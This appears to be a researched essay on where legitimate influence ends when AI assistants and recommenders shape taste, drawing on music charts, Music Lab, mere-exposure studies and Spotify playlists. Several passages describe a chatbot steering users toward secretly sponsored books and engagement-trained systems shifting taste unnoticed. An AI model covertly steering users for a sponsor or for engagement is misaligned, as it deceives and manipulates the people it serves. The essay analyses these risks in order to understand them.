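# Where legitimate influence ends when AI systems shape what people come to prefer

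## What is being asked, and the terms used

Recommending means selecting songs, products, articles or ideas for someone who has not searched through them herself. Radio programmers, record shops and critics did it by hand. Since the 1990s software has done more and more of it, and AI assistants, which advise users or act for them on request, now do it in conversation. What people hear and read affects what they come to like, so whoever makes the selection has some power over taste. Some uses of that power seem harmless or welcome, but others look like manipulation, meaning influence that wrongs a person by how it works on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

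Suppose a listener asks an assistant for new music every Friday. When she starts, she plays mostly folk. A year later she plays mostly electronic music, skips folk when it comes up, and would say her taste has changed. *Meet Studio*, Spotify's introduction to its experimental assistant, includes a similar sample request for a new playlist each Friday at five, made up of new releases that match the user's taste.

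Four different histories could lie behind her year:

- In the fit case, the assistant picked songs by how well they matched her request, and by nothing else.
- In the disclosed-payment case, a record label paid to have its electronic acts favoured, and a notice beside the songs told her so.
- In the hidden-payment case, the label paid for the same favour and nobody told her.
- In the listening-time case, no label paid anything. The company trained the system to maximise the time people spend listening, electronic music happened to keep people like her listening longer, and her taste moved. Nobody at the company intended that, or knew of it.

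In all four cases, she could hear the same songs in the same weeks, and her screen would look the same apart from the one notice. Measuring how much her taste changed therefore cannot distinguish the cases. If they deserve different verdicts, the reason must be what determined the song choices, what she knew, who benefited, or what she would think of the change once she understood it.

Spotify's Discovery Mode is a real programme that resembles the payment cases. It lets artists and labels mark songs as priorities, which makes Spotify's software more likely to recommend them, and Spotify charges a commission on streams of those songs wherever the programme is active. The company explains this on a public help page, where it also says that it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy. An economics paper, *"Dance to my Tune!" Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (2025),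 treats the programme as a bias in what users hear that content providers buy by accepting lower royalties. A listener who has read the help page knows that some songs are favoured but cannot learn from it which of Friday's songs those are, so her situation falls somewhere between the disclosed-payment case and the hidden one.

### Preference, taste, value, influence

A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which allows for preferences nobody can act on, such as a preference for one lottery result over another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, leaving out the mental evaluation. Philosophers who reject this approach point out that choices also depend on beliefs. If a listener plays the top song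 on a recommended list because she believes the songs are ranked from best fit to worst, her click reveals that belief at least as much as any liking for the song.

A taste is a lasting preference for a certain kind of experience, such as a musical genre. A value is a conviction about what matters that a person uses to judge her own preferences. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, borrow a broader definition, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The listener might hold that musicians should earn a living from their work, or that music deserves more attention than people give it while cooking. Either conviction could lead her to disapprove of one of her own tastes.

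Influence is the broadest term and covers anything that affects what a person notices, chooses, likes or values. Curation means selecting and ordering options for someone who cannot examine them all. Steering means selecting or describing options so that a person is more likely to choose a particular one. Curation and steering overlap, since a friend who sorts through a crate of records and leaves one on top has done both. None of these terms implies that the influence is legitimate or illegitimate.

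The listener's play history doesn't show whether her taste itself changed. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that many apparent changes of preference, including fashions and the effects of marketing, come from new information, prices or incomes while the underlying preferences stay the same. On their view, the listener may always have had a taste for electronic music, and the assistant informed her of good records she had never heard. On the rival view, a year of listening to electronic music gave her a new taste for it.

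### Five things an influence can change

| What changes | In the listener's case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| What she notices | Electronic tracks catch her attention on Fridays | Evidence that she saw or heard them, beyond a log of what the screen displayed |
| What she chooses | She plays them | Play records |
| What she likes once she tries it | She enjoys them while they play | Her rating straight afterwards |
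| What she likes lastingly | Months later she looks for such music unprompted | Her listening away from the assistant |
| What she values | She comes to think this music matters, or that folk does not | Her considered judgement |

Treating one row as if it were the next is always a mistake. People make it easily, and companies have a commercial reason to, because play records are cheap to collect and considered judgements are expensive.

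Noticing something is different from choosing it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited a personalised news service by comparing the articles logged as shown with the articles people clicked. The two matched on the same day 11.29 per cent of the time, compared with the 9.13 per cent predicted from the pool of candidate articles alone. People's clicks also covered a narrower spread of categories than the articles displayed. The logs did not capture everything readers saw, so the true link may be tighter. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people picked an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. When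 the chatbot also argued for them, 61.2 per cent did, so measuring prominence alone would have missed most of the effect.

What people choose is poor evidence of what they like. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) lists some of the reasons: people reply to a post because it angers them, click to find out what something is, or watch out of temptation. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, active persuasion nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books compared with an ordinary search page. Yet when everyone was offered a dollar in place of the book, the share who kept the book did not differ reliably between the groups. Nor were the people who used the chatbot more confident that their book suited them. Persuasion therefore changed what people chose without detectably raising or lowering their opinion of it. None of them had read the book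 yet, so the experiment can't show whether they would like it once they did.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that nobody can work out both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it from her behaviour alone. Doing so also requires assumptions about how people ought to choose. For example, someone who skips folk songs all night might dislike folk, or she might like it and have been impatient.

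Engineers at Spotify evidently thought that enjoying a song once and developing a lasting taste for it were different enough to need separate models. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system, used in parts of the app, that combined a prediction of whether a user would briefly engage with an item with a prediction of its "stickiness", the strength of the listening habit that would follow. What a person tries also limits what she can learn about her own tastes. In the economic model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), people learn their preferences from what they consume, and learn little when the things they try always come bundled together. If every electronic track on her Friday playlist is also slow, instrumental and suited to working, she could enjoy the playlist for a year without learning which of those qualities she likes.

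The last step, from liking to valuing, fails because people also have preferences about their preferences, called second-order preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the addict who prefers not to prefer smoking. A milder example is a listener who can no longer sit through a quiet song and wishes she could. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

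The five can still affect one another. People often act first and form the preference afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated an option more highly after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone exploring unfamiliar music is in roughly that position. Influencing what she notices may well change what she values, but showing that it did requires evidence for each stage.

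### How software selects, and why it cannot avoid doing so

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user, usually from records of past behaviour. Many work by finding patterns across people, such as that people who liked one item also liked another. Large systems commonly use a fast retrieval stage to cut the catalogue down to a set of candidates, then a slower ranking stage to put the candidates in order. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for retrieval. One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each item, and the software looks for items whose numbers best match the user's.

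What counts as a good match depends on the goal in training. Matveev and colleagues trained their system on a public dataset of music listening, without deploying it, to maximise this sum over a run of recommended tracks:

$$\sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t}\left(\text{like}_t + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\text{share}_t\right)$$

Here *like* is 1 if the user presses the like button and 0 otherwise, and *share* is the fraction of the track she plays. A like counts as much as ten complete listens, and a like ten tracks from now counts about a third as much as a like now. The sum has no term for what she will enjoy next year. It also gives an early track the same credit for later likes whether the track suited her mood or shifted her taste.

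The listening-time case can come about in this way without anyone wanting it. The components it needs are in commercial use. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system, live at Spotify since March 2025, that learns what mix of content types, such as music and podcasts, to offer. It is trained to increase short-term engagement, and it beat its predecessor on measures including total minutes streamed. The test did not measure whether anyone's taste changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to showing an unplanned effect, in a field experiment on another kind of content. A platform ran a campaign, and its recommender appears to have used people's responses to change what it showed them afterwards, across 38 categories. The shifts were small. In the group where celebrity content rose most, its share of users'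 feeds grew by 1.71 per cent in relative terms. This was a change in what people were shown, which is the first link in the chain.

A conversational assistant may call on a recommender or a search engine to select music, but its language model also learns a good deal about music from general training. In the tests reported in *Reddit2Deezer* (2026), a small general-purpose model with no training for the task recommended music far better than two systems built to match requests with recordings. Unlike a system that only returns a ranked list, the assistant also writes a reply. As Salvi and colleagues put it, the same model answers the question, decides which products to highlight and frames them. A playlist feature described in Spotify's *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets* attaches a one-line reason to every song. Such a reason may be meant to inform the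 listener or to sell her the song, and she can't easily tell which. Developers can separate selecting the songs from writing about them. The music recommender in *Two Views, One Voice* (2026) finds the songs in one step and words the answer in another, so that outsiders can inspect how it made each decision.

The assistant cannot avoid influencing her, because the catalogue is so large. The streaming service Deezer offers more than 120 million tracks, according to *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026). At three minutes each, they would take nearly 700 years to play. The assistant has to put something first on Friday, and even an alphabetical or random order would shape what she hears. Leaving her to search for herself would not help much, because she asked for music she does not know about and cannot type its name. If the assistant declined to answer, she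 would fall back on radio, friends and charts, which also influence her.

Kanwal and Tran reach the same conclusion on theoretical grounds. They discuss a proposed rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test and little else does, so the rule would often recommend inaction. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The remaining question is which kinds of influence are acceptable, and compared with what.

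### Why music, and where the comparison may fail

Music is a good place to look for an answer because charts, radio and streaming have left a long record of what people heard and bought. A song takes about three minutes to try, so experiments are quick to run. Regulators have also had to decide which paid influence was tolerable, most famously in the case of payola, which is undisclosed payment for airplay.

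Little is at stake in the music example. Hardly anyone thinks a taste for electronic music is worse than a taste for folk, so any objection to the listener's year must be to how her taste changed, which is the question here. But a rule strict enough for songs may be far too lax for loans, medicines or politics, where people can come to real harm by ending up with the wrong preferences.

The other weakness is that radio was a one-way medium. A station played the same song to everyone in range, whereas an assistant answers each person separately and adapts to what they say. Bengio and colleagues report recent research suggesting that an AI system's output persuades people more when their dealings with it have been long and personal. An assistant is also harder to supervise. Anyone could tape a broadcast and count the records, but a conversational system, as Salvi and colleagues point out, is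 difficult to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs, which belong to the company that runs it.

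## What charts and radio changed: being heard and being liked

A pop chart shows listeners what other people have bought, and a radio station's playlist determines which songs they hear repeatedly. Either might change what people like. Ordinary sales records can't show whether it does, because there is no record of what the same people would have bought without the chart or the playlist. People may have bought a number-one single because they liked it or because it was number one, and the sales figures would look the same.

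In 2004 researchers at Columbia University opened Music Lab, a website where they could run the same small music market many times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes how they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers, and offered them songs by 48 unknown bands. Participants chose a song from a menu of band names and titles and rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it") while it played. They then decided whether to download the song for free, which they could do only after playing it.

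A fifth of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the names. The rest went into separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The researchers ran two experiments, each with eight worlds and one group that saw no counts. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person, with the counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like a chart.

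The design depended on participants not already knowing the songs. Salganik and colleagues left out bands that had toured widely or drawn a lot of traffic online, and neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of the rest. When participants were asked about a band that did not exist, about 15 per cent said they had at least heard of it, which is a reason for caution about surveys of musical taste.

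### Inequality and luck

Both of the main measures start from a song's market share, *m*, which is its downloads divided by all the downloads in that world. For inequality the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For *S* songs whose shares add up to 1, it is

$$G=\frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|m_i-m_j\right|$$

It equals 0 when every song has the same share and comes close to 1 when one song takes everything. For unpredictability they compared the worlds with one another. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and a song's unpredictability is the average gap between its shares in the two worlds of a pair:

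$$u_i=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

The figure for the whole market is the average over all 48 songs. Because the independent group formed only one world, the researchers randomly split it in half, compared the halves, and repeated this a thousand times.

Seeing other people's choices raised both measures. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.24 for the independent group in the first experiment and between 0.28 and 0.42 for the eight worlds with counts. In the second experiment, where the menu also ranked the songs, the coefficient was 0.19 for the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 for the worlds. Salganik and Watts compare the increase from the first experiment to the second with the difference in income inequality between countries like France and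 countries like Nigeria.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, gives figures for the unpredictability. In the ranked experiment, a song's share differed by about 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, compared with 0.4 points between halves of the independent group. That is a large difference, since the average share among 48 songs is only 2.1%. The songs were the same in each world, and the listeners differed only by chance. In the unranked experiment, the gaps were 0.8 points between worlds and 0.5 points between halves of the independent group.

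Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent group, so "quality" here means only how well the song did with this crowd when nobody could see anyone else's choices. Better songs did better on average, the best ones rarely flopped, and the worst rarely became hits. Songs in between could end up nearly anywhere. Salganik and Watts calculated how much knowing every song's independent share would help a record executive predict the songs' success before releasing all 48 into one of the ranked worlds. That knowledge reduced the forecasting error by only 16 per cent compared with assuming that all the songs would sell equally well.

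A third experiment showed that taste still mattered. Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older and came from more countries. Inequality in the worlds with counts was about as high as before, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of younger listeners, but among the older listeners it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

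### Trying a song and liking it

Listeners first decided whether to play a song, then whether to download it. Popularity affected the first decision. In the unranked experiment, people who saw the download counts had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the song that was then most popular and a 7 per cent chance of playing one of average popularity. When the menu ranked the songs by popularity, those chances were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent. Part of the increase came from position alone. Krumme and colleagues found that even in the independent group, where the order was random, people were more likely to click on songs near the top of the column.

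The ratings and the downloads per listen are the places to look for an effect on liking. This is how they came out in the two experiments that used a single column:

| Participants | Listens per person | Downloads per 100 listens | Average rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger crowd, counts shown | 3.5 | 40.1 | 3.31 |
| Younger crowd, no counts | 3.9 | 38.8 | 3.22 |
| Older crowd, counts shown | 7.2 | 19.3 | 2.70 |
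| Older crowd, no counts | 8.1 | 14.3 | 2.55 |

People who saw the download counts gave slightly higher ratings and kept more of what they played. This may be because they played a different mixture of songs, not because knowing a song was popular made it sound better. Imagine a market with two songs, one that everybody rates at four stars and one that everybody rates at two. If listeners divide their plays evenly, the average rating is 3.0. If download counts send eight plays in ten to the better song, the average rises to 3.6, though nobody has changed their mind about either song. The older crowd's figures fit this explanation quite well. Songs differed more in how often those listeners kept them after a play, so guiding people towards the good ones would have made more difference. The gap in downloads per listen between those who saw the counts and those who didn't was indeed wider in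 that crowd.

Krumme and colleagues built a model on the assumption that popularity changes only which songs people try. A simulated listener first picks a song to try, with a probability that depends on its title, screen position and download count. She then downloads it with a probability that is fixed for each song, regardless of the count. After the researchers tuned one parameter, the strength of the download count's influence, the model produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the ranked experiment, compared with a real average of 0.51, and 0.40 for the unranked one, compared with 0.35. They conclude that social influence affected which songs people tried but had no direct effect on which ones they kept.

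That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A model can reproduce the overall pattern even if its account of how individual listeners reacted is wrong. The other supporting observation, that songs with attractive titles were no more likely to be downloaded once played, comes from the independent group, whose members never saw a count. A direct test would show some people a high count and others a low one for the same song, then compare their ratings. The researchers would also have to decide who heard the song, since people who pick a song for its title may differ from people who pick it for its popularity. Even then, the ratings would reflect a first hearing, which participants could cut short, and not a lasting taste.

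Downloads in the independent group are an imperfect measure of a song's quality. People in that group chose what to play by name alone, so their downloads reflect both how inviting a title was and how good the song was. These two things turned out to be almost unrelated.

If popularity works by directing attention, it can serve listeners well. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of a ranked market to 100,000 plays, downloads rose from about 39 to about 51 per 100 plays as the better songs moved to the top. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses the same kind of model to compare ways of ordering songs, and proves that a ranking designed to maximise expected downloads always does better when listeners can also see the download counts. The proof relies on the model's assumption that a download means the listener liked the song.

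### False hits and how long they last

All those counts were true. Salganik and Watts next tested false ones in an experiment with 12,207 participants, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let a market run for a while and then reversed the popularity ranking in two of its worlds. The top song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts with the bottom song, which had 9. The second song swapped with the forty-seventh, and so on. After that, each new download was added accurately to the false counts.

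For most songs the false popularity became real, in that later visitors downloaded the promoted songs more and the demoted songs less. The very best songs were the exception and recovered over time. People downloaded fewer songs in total than in worlds with true counts, presumably because the menu was sending them to music they didn't much care for. (Whether it wronged them as well is a question about manipulation.)

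Van de Rijt reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and thinks the recovery was more general. The inversion had swapped 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it favoured the song that independent listeners downloaded less. In all 20, the weaker song's lead shrank as the experiment went on. The inversion had put the best song at the bottom of a long scrolling list, but among the second half of participants it still beat the worst song, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with what Salganik and Watts found, because many promoted songs were losing ground when the experiment stopped but were still well above where they would have been without the inversion.

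He explains this with a condition for what he calls lock-in. An inferior option keeps its lead only if the crowd's past choices make the next person's chance of choosing it at least as high as its share of those choices. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by accident 95 per cent of the early choosers took A. If newcomers settle halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose A. Once they are as numerous as the early choosers, A's share has fallen to 75 per cent. The next arrivals then choose A 45 per cent of the time, and its lead keeps shrinking.

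The same arithmetic gives the speed of the correction, which matters a good deal in practice. Let newcomers put weight *w* on the tally and the remaining 1 − *w* on their own preference. On average, the excess of A's share over its natural 15 per cent shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(1-w)}$$

where *n* is the number of choices made so far. With *w* at one half, A loses its majority once the tally has grown about fivefold. With *w* at 0.9, the tally has to grow almost 4,000-fold. Popularity would correct itself in the end in both cases, but in a market where new songs arrive every week, the second false hit would have had its whole career first.

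Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough to see whether a false lead would last. He gave 5,068 people, recruited online, seven choices between two options, including a choice between two pieces of music. In each case he gave a false lead of about 93 per cent to the less popular option, which 31 to 41 per cent of people chose on their own. The false tallies raised that option's share to about half among the first hundred people who saw them. Later participants saw a narrower lead and copied it less, and all seven leads reversed.

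His claim is about the songs' final ranking. He does not dispute that popularity makes markets more unequal, or that a song's share can vary from world to world. When he split each Music Lab world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, the later half's ranking was closer than the earlier half's to the independent group's ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. Differences in share may last longer than differences in rank. In the 100,000-play simulation by Krumme and colleagues, unpredictability fell only to about two thirds of its original level when listeners saw counts, and almost vanished when they did not.

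The result changed when people could no longer see both options. In a further version with 550 participants, van de Rijt showed each person only what two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same thing, the newcomer got it automatically. The inferior option locked in for two of the seven choices, one about elections and one about environmental measures, but not for the music. He concludes that when something mediocre stays on top, it is more likely because people could not try the alternatives than because they cannot resist a crowd. An assistant that offers a dozen songs is closer to this version than to Music Lab, where anyone could scroll through all 48, because listeners can't correct a ranking by choosing songs that never appear in it.

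### Hearing a song again

Music Lab studied people hearing songs for the first time, but radio's particular power is repetition. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. If he was right, whoever controls the playlist influences enjoyment as well as attention.

*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) tested this with short orchestral excerpts. Each of 40 students heard six excerpts, two of them twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. They then rated those six and six new ones on a seven-point scale. Half the students listened closely, because they had to name the lead instrument each time. The other half heard the music quietly in one ear while they followed a story in the other and pressed buttons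 whenever certain words came up.

Among close listeners, liking peaked after 8 plays. Their average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65, and after 32 plays they liked an excerpt no better than one they had never heard. Among background listeners, who had been following the story, liking kept rising through 32 plays. The effect size for that rise was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no common trend and 1 means every student followed the same one. The pattern was weaker for sequences of bare piano notes. Background listeners again gave higher ratings to the sequences they had heard more often (effect size 0.42), while close listeners showed no change.

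The background listeners in the piano experiment also had almost no memory of which sequences they had heard, so they could not have identified what had changed their liking. In contrast, *Listen, Learn, Like!*, a brain-imaging study, found that participants both preferred and better recognised the melodies they had heard most often. Memory may often accompany the effect, but the piano result suggests it doesn't have to. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on listeners noticing the influence themselves.

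Psychologists have two main explanations for the new liking, with different implications for its legitimacy. The first is that a familiar tune is easier for the brain to process, and listeners mistake this ease for quality in the tune. This explanation predicts that people who remember hearing the tune before will discount the feeling. The second is that unfamiliar things make people slightly wary, harmless contact removes the wariness, and boredom eventually sets in. Szpunar and colleagues found some support for both. Close listeners' liking rose and then fell, which fits the second explanation. Liking without memory in the piano experiment fits the first, but in the orchestral experiment the background listeners' liking and memory rose together, which the first does not predict.

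It is uncertain how far the decline after overexposure applies to music. Szpunar and colleagues packed all 32 plays into a session of under an hour, and no radio station repeats music that often. In Madison and Schiölde's *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (2017), fifteen adults took home 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts in broadly popular styles and played each one daily for about four weeks while they cooked, drove or did housework. The group's liking rose steadily over 28 plays, for both the simplest and the most complex music, and showed no decline. The number of plays accounted for roughly a fifth of the relevant variation in ratings (an omega squared of 0.197). Four participants did show a slight late drop, almost entirely for the simpler pieces, but it was within the range of chance.

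This is the closest of these experiments to ordinary listening, but it has weaknesses. The participants were volunteers from one researcher's circle of acquaintances, keen enough on music to give it 40 minutes a day. Every excerpt received the full 28 plays, so there were no unplayed excerpts to show how ratings would have drifted anyway. Still, a larger body of work points the same way on overexposure. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that, overall, liking rose with exposure and then fell, although the fall appeared for things people looked at and not for things they heard.

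Some researchers have failed to find the effect. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that Chow and colleagues did not find it in a study using faces. Chow and colleagues suggested a possible "decline effect", in which a finding fades as researchers test it on broader groups of people, but also thought that faces might be a special case and songs more susceptible. Madison and Schiölde, reviewing earlier studies of music, list some in which liking rose after a single repetition, some in which it fell after several, and one in which it did not change. Treating any single figure as the size of the effect would be a mistake.

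None of these experiments measured lasting taste. The students rated the excerpts minutes after hearing them. Madison and Schiölde took their last ratings while the daily plays were still going on, so nobody knows whether the liking lasted after the plays stopped. The participants also grew fonder of particular pieces, which doesn't show that they grew fonder of a genre. The best predictor of liking in Madison and Schiölde's study was whether a person already listened to similar music. Years of exposure to a style may have produced that liking, or people may have spent years listening to the style because they liked it.

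### What radio evidence cannot show

Almost all the evidence from radio's history is ambiguous in the same way. Szpunar and colleagues mention that radio and television exposure has well-known effects on record sales, and that audiences clamour for songs and later tire of the ones they hear most. They rightly offer this as anecdote. A station makes money by holding an audience, so its programmers choose records they expect listeners to enjoy, and those records would outsell others even if airplay influenced nobody.

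Timing alone doesn't show whether airplay increases sales. If a record's sales rise a week after a station adds it, the airplay may have caused the rise, or the station's programmer may have predicted it. The record company may also have promoted the song to stations, shops and magazines in the same week. Charts pose a similar problem, although researchers have made some progress on it. Van de Rijt cites field studies in which music charts and bestseller lists modestly increased sales by giving more exposure to songs and books that were already widely known. However, sales data only show what people chose, not whether they developed a lasting taste for it.

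Better evidence would come from cases where airplay changed for reasons unrelated to what listeners already wanted. A law requiring stations to play a minimum share of domestic songs might provide such a case, as might a bribe to a disc jockey, but neither would fully isolate the effect of airplay. A quota also encourages domestic bands to record more and labels to spend more on them, so it changes the supply of music as well as the playlist. A disc jockey who values his job will more readily take a bribe for a record he thinks his audience will tolerate, so even bribed airplay partly depends on listeners' existing tastes.

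The idea that radio fixes people's taste for life in their youth is even harder to test. If people of sixty prefer the songs that stations played when they were twenty, repetition could explain it, but so could the friends, parties and love affairs they associate with those songs. Comparing old songs with current ones is also unfair, because the old songs still played are mostly the ones people liked, while a current playlist includes many that everyone will have forgotten in a year. And because everyone within range of a station heard the same broadcast, researchers could seldom find a comparable group of twenty-year-olds in the same town who had grown up with a different one.

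## What streaming playlists changed

Streaming removed one of the obstacles that make radio hard to study. Spotify publishes daily play counts for the 200 most-played songs in each country, and tracking websites record which songs are on which playlists each day. Economists can therefore see how a song's plays change when it is added to a playlist with millions of followers.

A playlist also works rather like a radio station, since a listener can press play and leave it running. The main kinds differ in who chooses the songs:

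| Kind | Example | Who or what chooses | Same list for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | Today's Top Hits, New Music Friday | Spotify's staff | Yes, worldwide or within a country |
| Chart-based | Global Top 50 | A fixed rule that takes the most-played songs of a day or two earlier | Yes |
| Personalised | Discover Weekly | Software that tailors the list to each user | No |
| Third-party | Lists run by record labels or private users | The list's owner | Yes |

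Anyone can start a playlist, but few attract a large audience. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, found that Spotify owned all 25 of the most-followed playlists in 2017, and that its editors chose the songs for 24 of them. Among the top 1,000 playlists, Spotify's editorial lists had over three quarters of the followers, while the three major record companies' lists together had less than 7 per cent. Personalised playlists have since become more conversational. Spotify's DJ, which mixes songs with spoken commentary, has taken listeners' requests since 2025.

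Playlists still account for a minority of listening. Schnidman (2024) found that, among 10 million listeners, 42 per cent of listening came from people's own collections and 24 per cent from the general catalogue. Editorial playlists and algorithmic radio contributed 15 per cent each, and algorithmic playlists 3 per cent. These shares are weak evidence of where tastes come from, because people may have discovered songs in their collections through playlists.

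### Separating a playlist's effect from an editor's judgement

As with radio, the effect of playlists is hard to measure because editors choose songs they expect to do well. Spotify's editors also test songs on smaller lists before promoting the successful ones to lists like Today's Top Hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel got around this problem in three ways, using data from 26 countries.

On 5 October 2017, Spotify's editors added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits. The combined following of all the playlists carrying the song rose from 11.6 million to 29.2 million, and its US plays rose by roughly 100,000 a day. Four weeks later the editors removed it, and its daily plays fell by about as much. A song's popularity usually changes gradually, so when its plays jump on the day it joins a list, the list probably caused the jump.

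Aguiar and Waldfogel then averaged over all such events, following each song for 30 days before and after and allowing for its usual level of plays in each country and for the day of the week. They couldn't tell at what hour a song had joined, so they compared the last day it was certainly off the list with the first day it was certainly on it throughout. To make large and small countries comparable, they expressed a song's daily plays per million of the country's yearly total. On this scale, joining Today's Top Hits added 3.35 plays and leaving it took away 2.76, an average effect of about 3.05. The value of a place on the list is then

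$$3.052 \times 74.4 \times 1.004 \times 85{,}047 \approx 19.4\ \text{million plays}$$

where 74.4 is the average number of days a song stays on the list, 1.004 is the average number of times it joins, and 85,047 is the yearly total across the 26 countries, in millions. That is nearly a quarter of the average plays of songs on the list. At Spotify's estimated royalty rate it was worth about $77,000, which gives some idea of what a bribe for a place might have been worth. The effect per follower is small, at one extra play a day for every 70 or so followers. Some of it may not be the list's doing at all, since plays were already climbing before the editors acted.

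The Global Top 50 allows a cleaner comparison because no editor chooses the songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel could see which song would have been 51st had the list been longer, and it was almost as popular as the 50th. They measured how far plays fell from each rank to the next:

$$\log\left(\frac{s_r}{s_{r-1}}\right)$$

An earlier chart determined which songs made the list. Around the cutoff, plays fell by about 2 per cent per rank, but between 50th, the last place on the list, and 51st, they fell by about 6 per cent. The extra drop amounts to some 59,000 plays a day, or about 3 million over a typical stay on the list. This estimate applies to songs at the bottom of the list, and the effect at the top could be different.

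Neither method works for New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 songs for each country, because most of the songs come out the day they appear on it and have no earlier plays to compare. But the editors often rank the same song differently in different countries. Aguiar and Waldfogel used those differences to estimate

$$D_{ic}=\alpha_{r}+\mu_c+\eta_i+\varepsilon_{ic}$$

*D* is 1 if song *i* later reaches country *c*'s daily top 200 and 0 otherwise. η stands for the song's own appeal, μ for the country, ε for chance, and α for the effect of being at rank *r*. If a song is third in Canada and thirtieth in the United States, comparing the two countries cancels out its appeal.

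Before controlling for songs' appeal, a song ranked first was over 80 percentage points more likely to reach the top 200 than a song ranked fiftieth. After controlling for it, the gap was just under 50 points, so more than a third of the apparent advantage came from editors putting promising songs first. The advantage was 18 points at rank 10 and 4 at rank 20. First place on the US list added about 14 million plays, and fifth place added about 2.1 million.

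This method assumes that a song appeals equally to listeners in different countries, which is doubtful. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared only countries that share a language, or left out each country's domestic music, the results barely changed. They also got similar, though less precise, estimates from a method based on foreign songs ranking lower in large markets, where more domestic songs compete for the places. In all three methods, the play counts cover only songs in the top 200, so the effect on an obscure song could be larger or smaller.

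### Discovery and bargaining power

Control of the lists also gives Spotify leverage over its suppliers. The three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) own most of the music people listen to, and people in the industry generally believe that Spotify pays more for it than for music from independent labels. Spotify could therefore save money by promoting independent songs that its users like just as much.

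*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) followed 519,810 new songs across 3,267 new-music playlists from 2017 to early 2020. In that time the number of places on the lists roughly doubled, from 115,000 to 237,000. Nearly all the additional songs that curators tried were independent. The number of new independent songs on the lists rose from about 2,000 a week to almost 4,000, while the number from major labels stayed below 1,000. For every additional 1,000 independent songs that curators tried, about 32 more reached a Spotify list with at least a million followers within a year. When places are weighted by each list's followers, the independent share rose from 38 per cent in late 2017 to 55 per cent in early 2020.

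A streaming service risks less than a radio station when it tries an unfamiliar song. All of the station's listeners have to hear the song and some will change station, but a Spotify user can skip it and stay on Spotify. Meanwhile, the major labels kept about 90 per cent of US radio airplay among the top 100 songs. Aguiar and colleagues suspect that the labels' close ties to stations also help explain the difference between radio and streaming.

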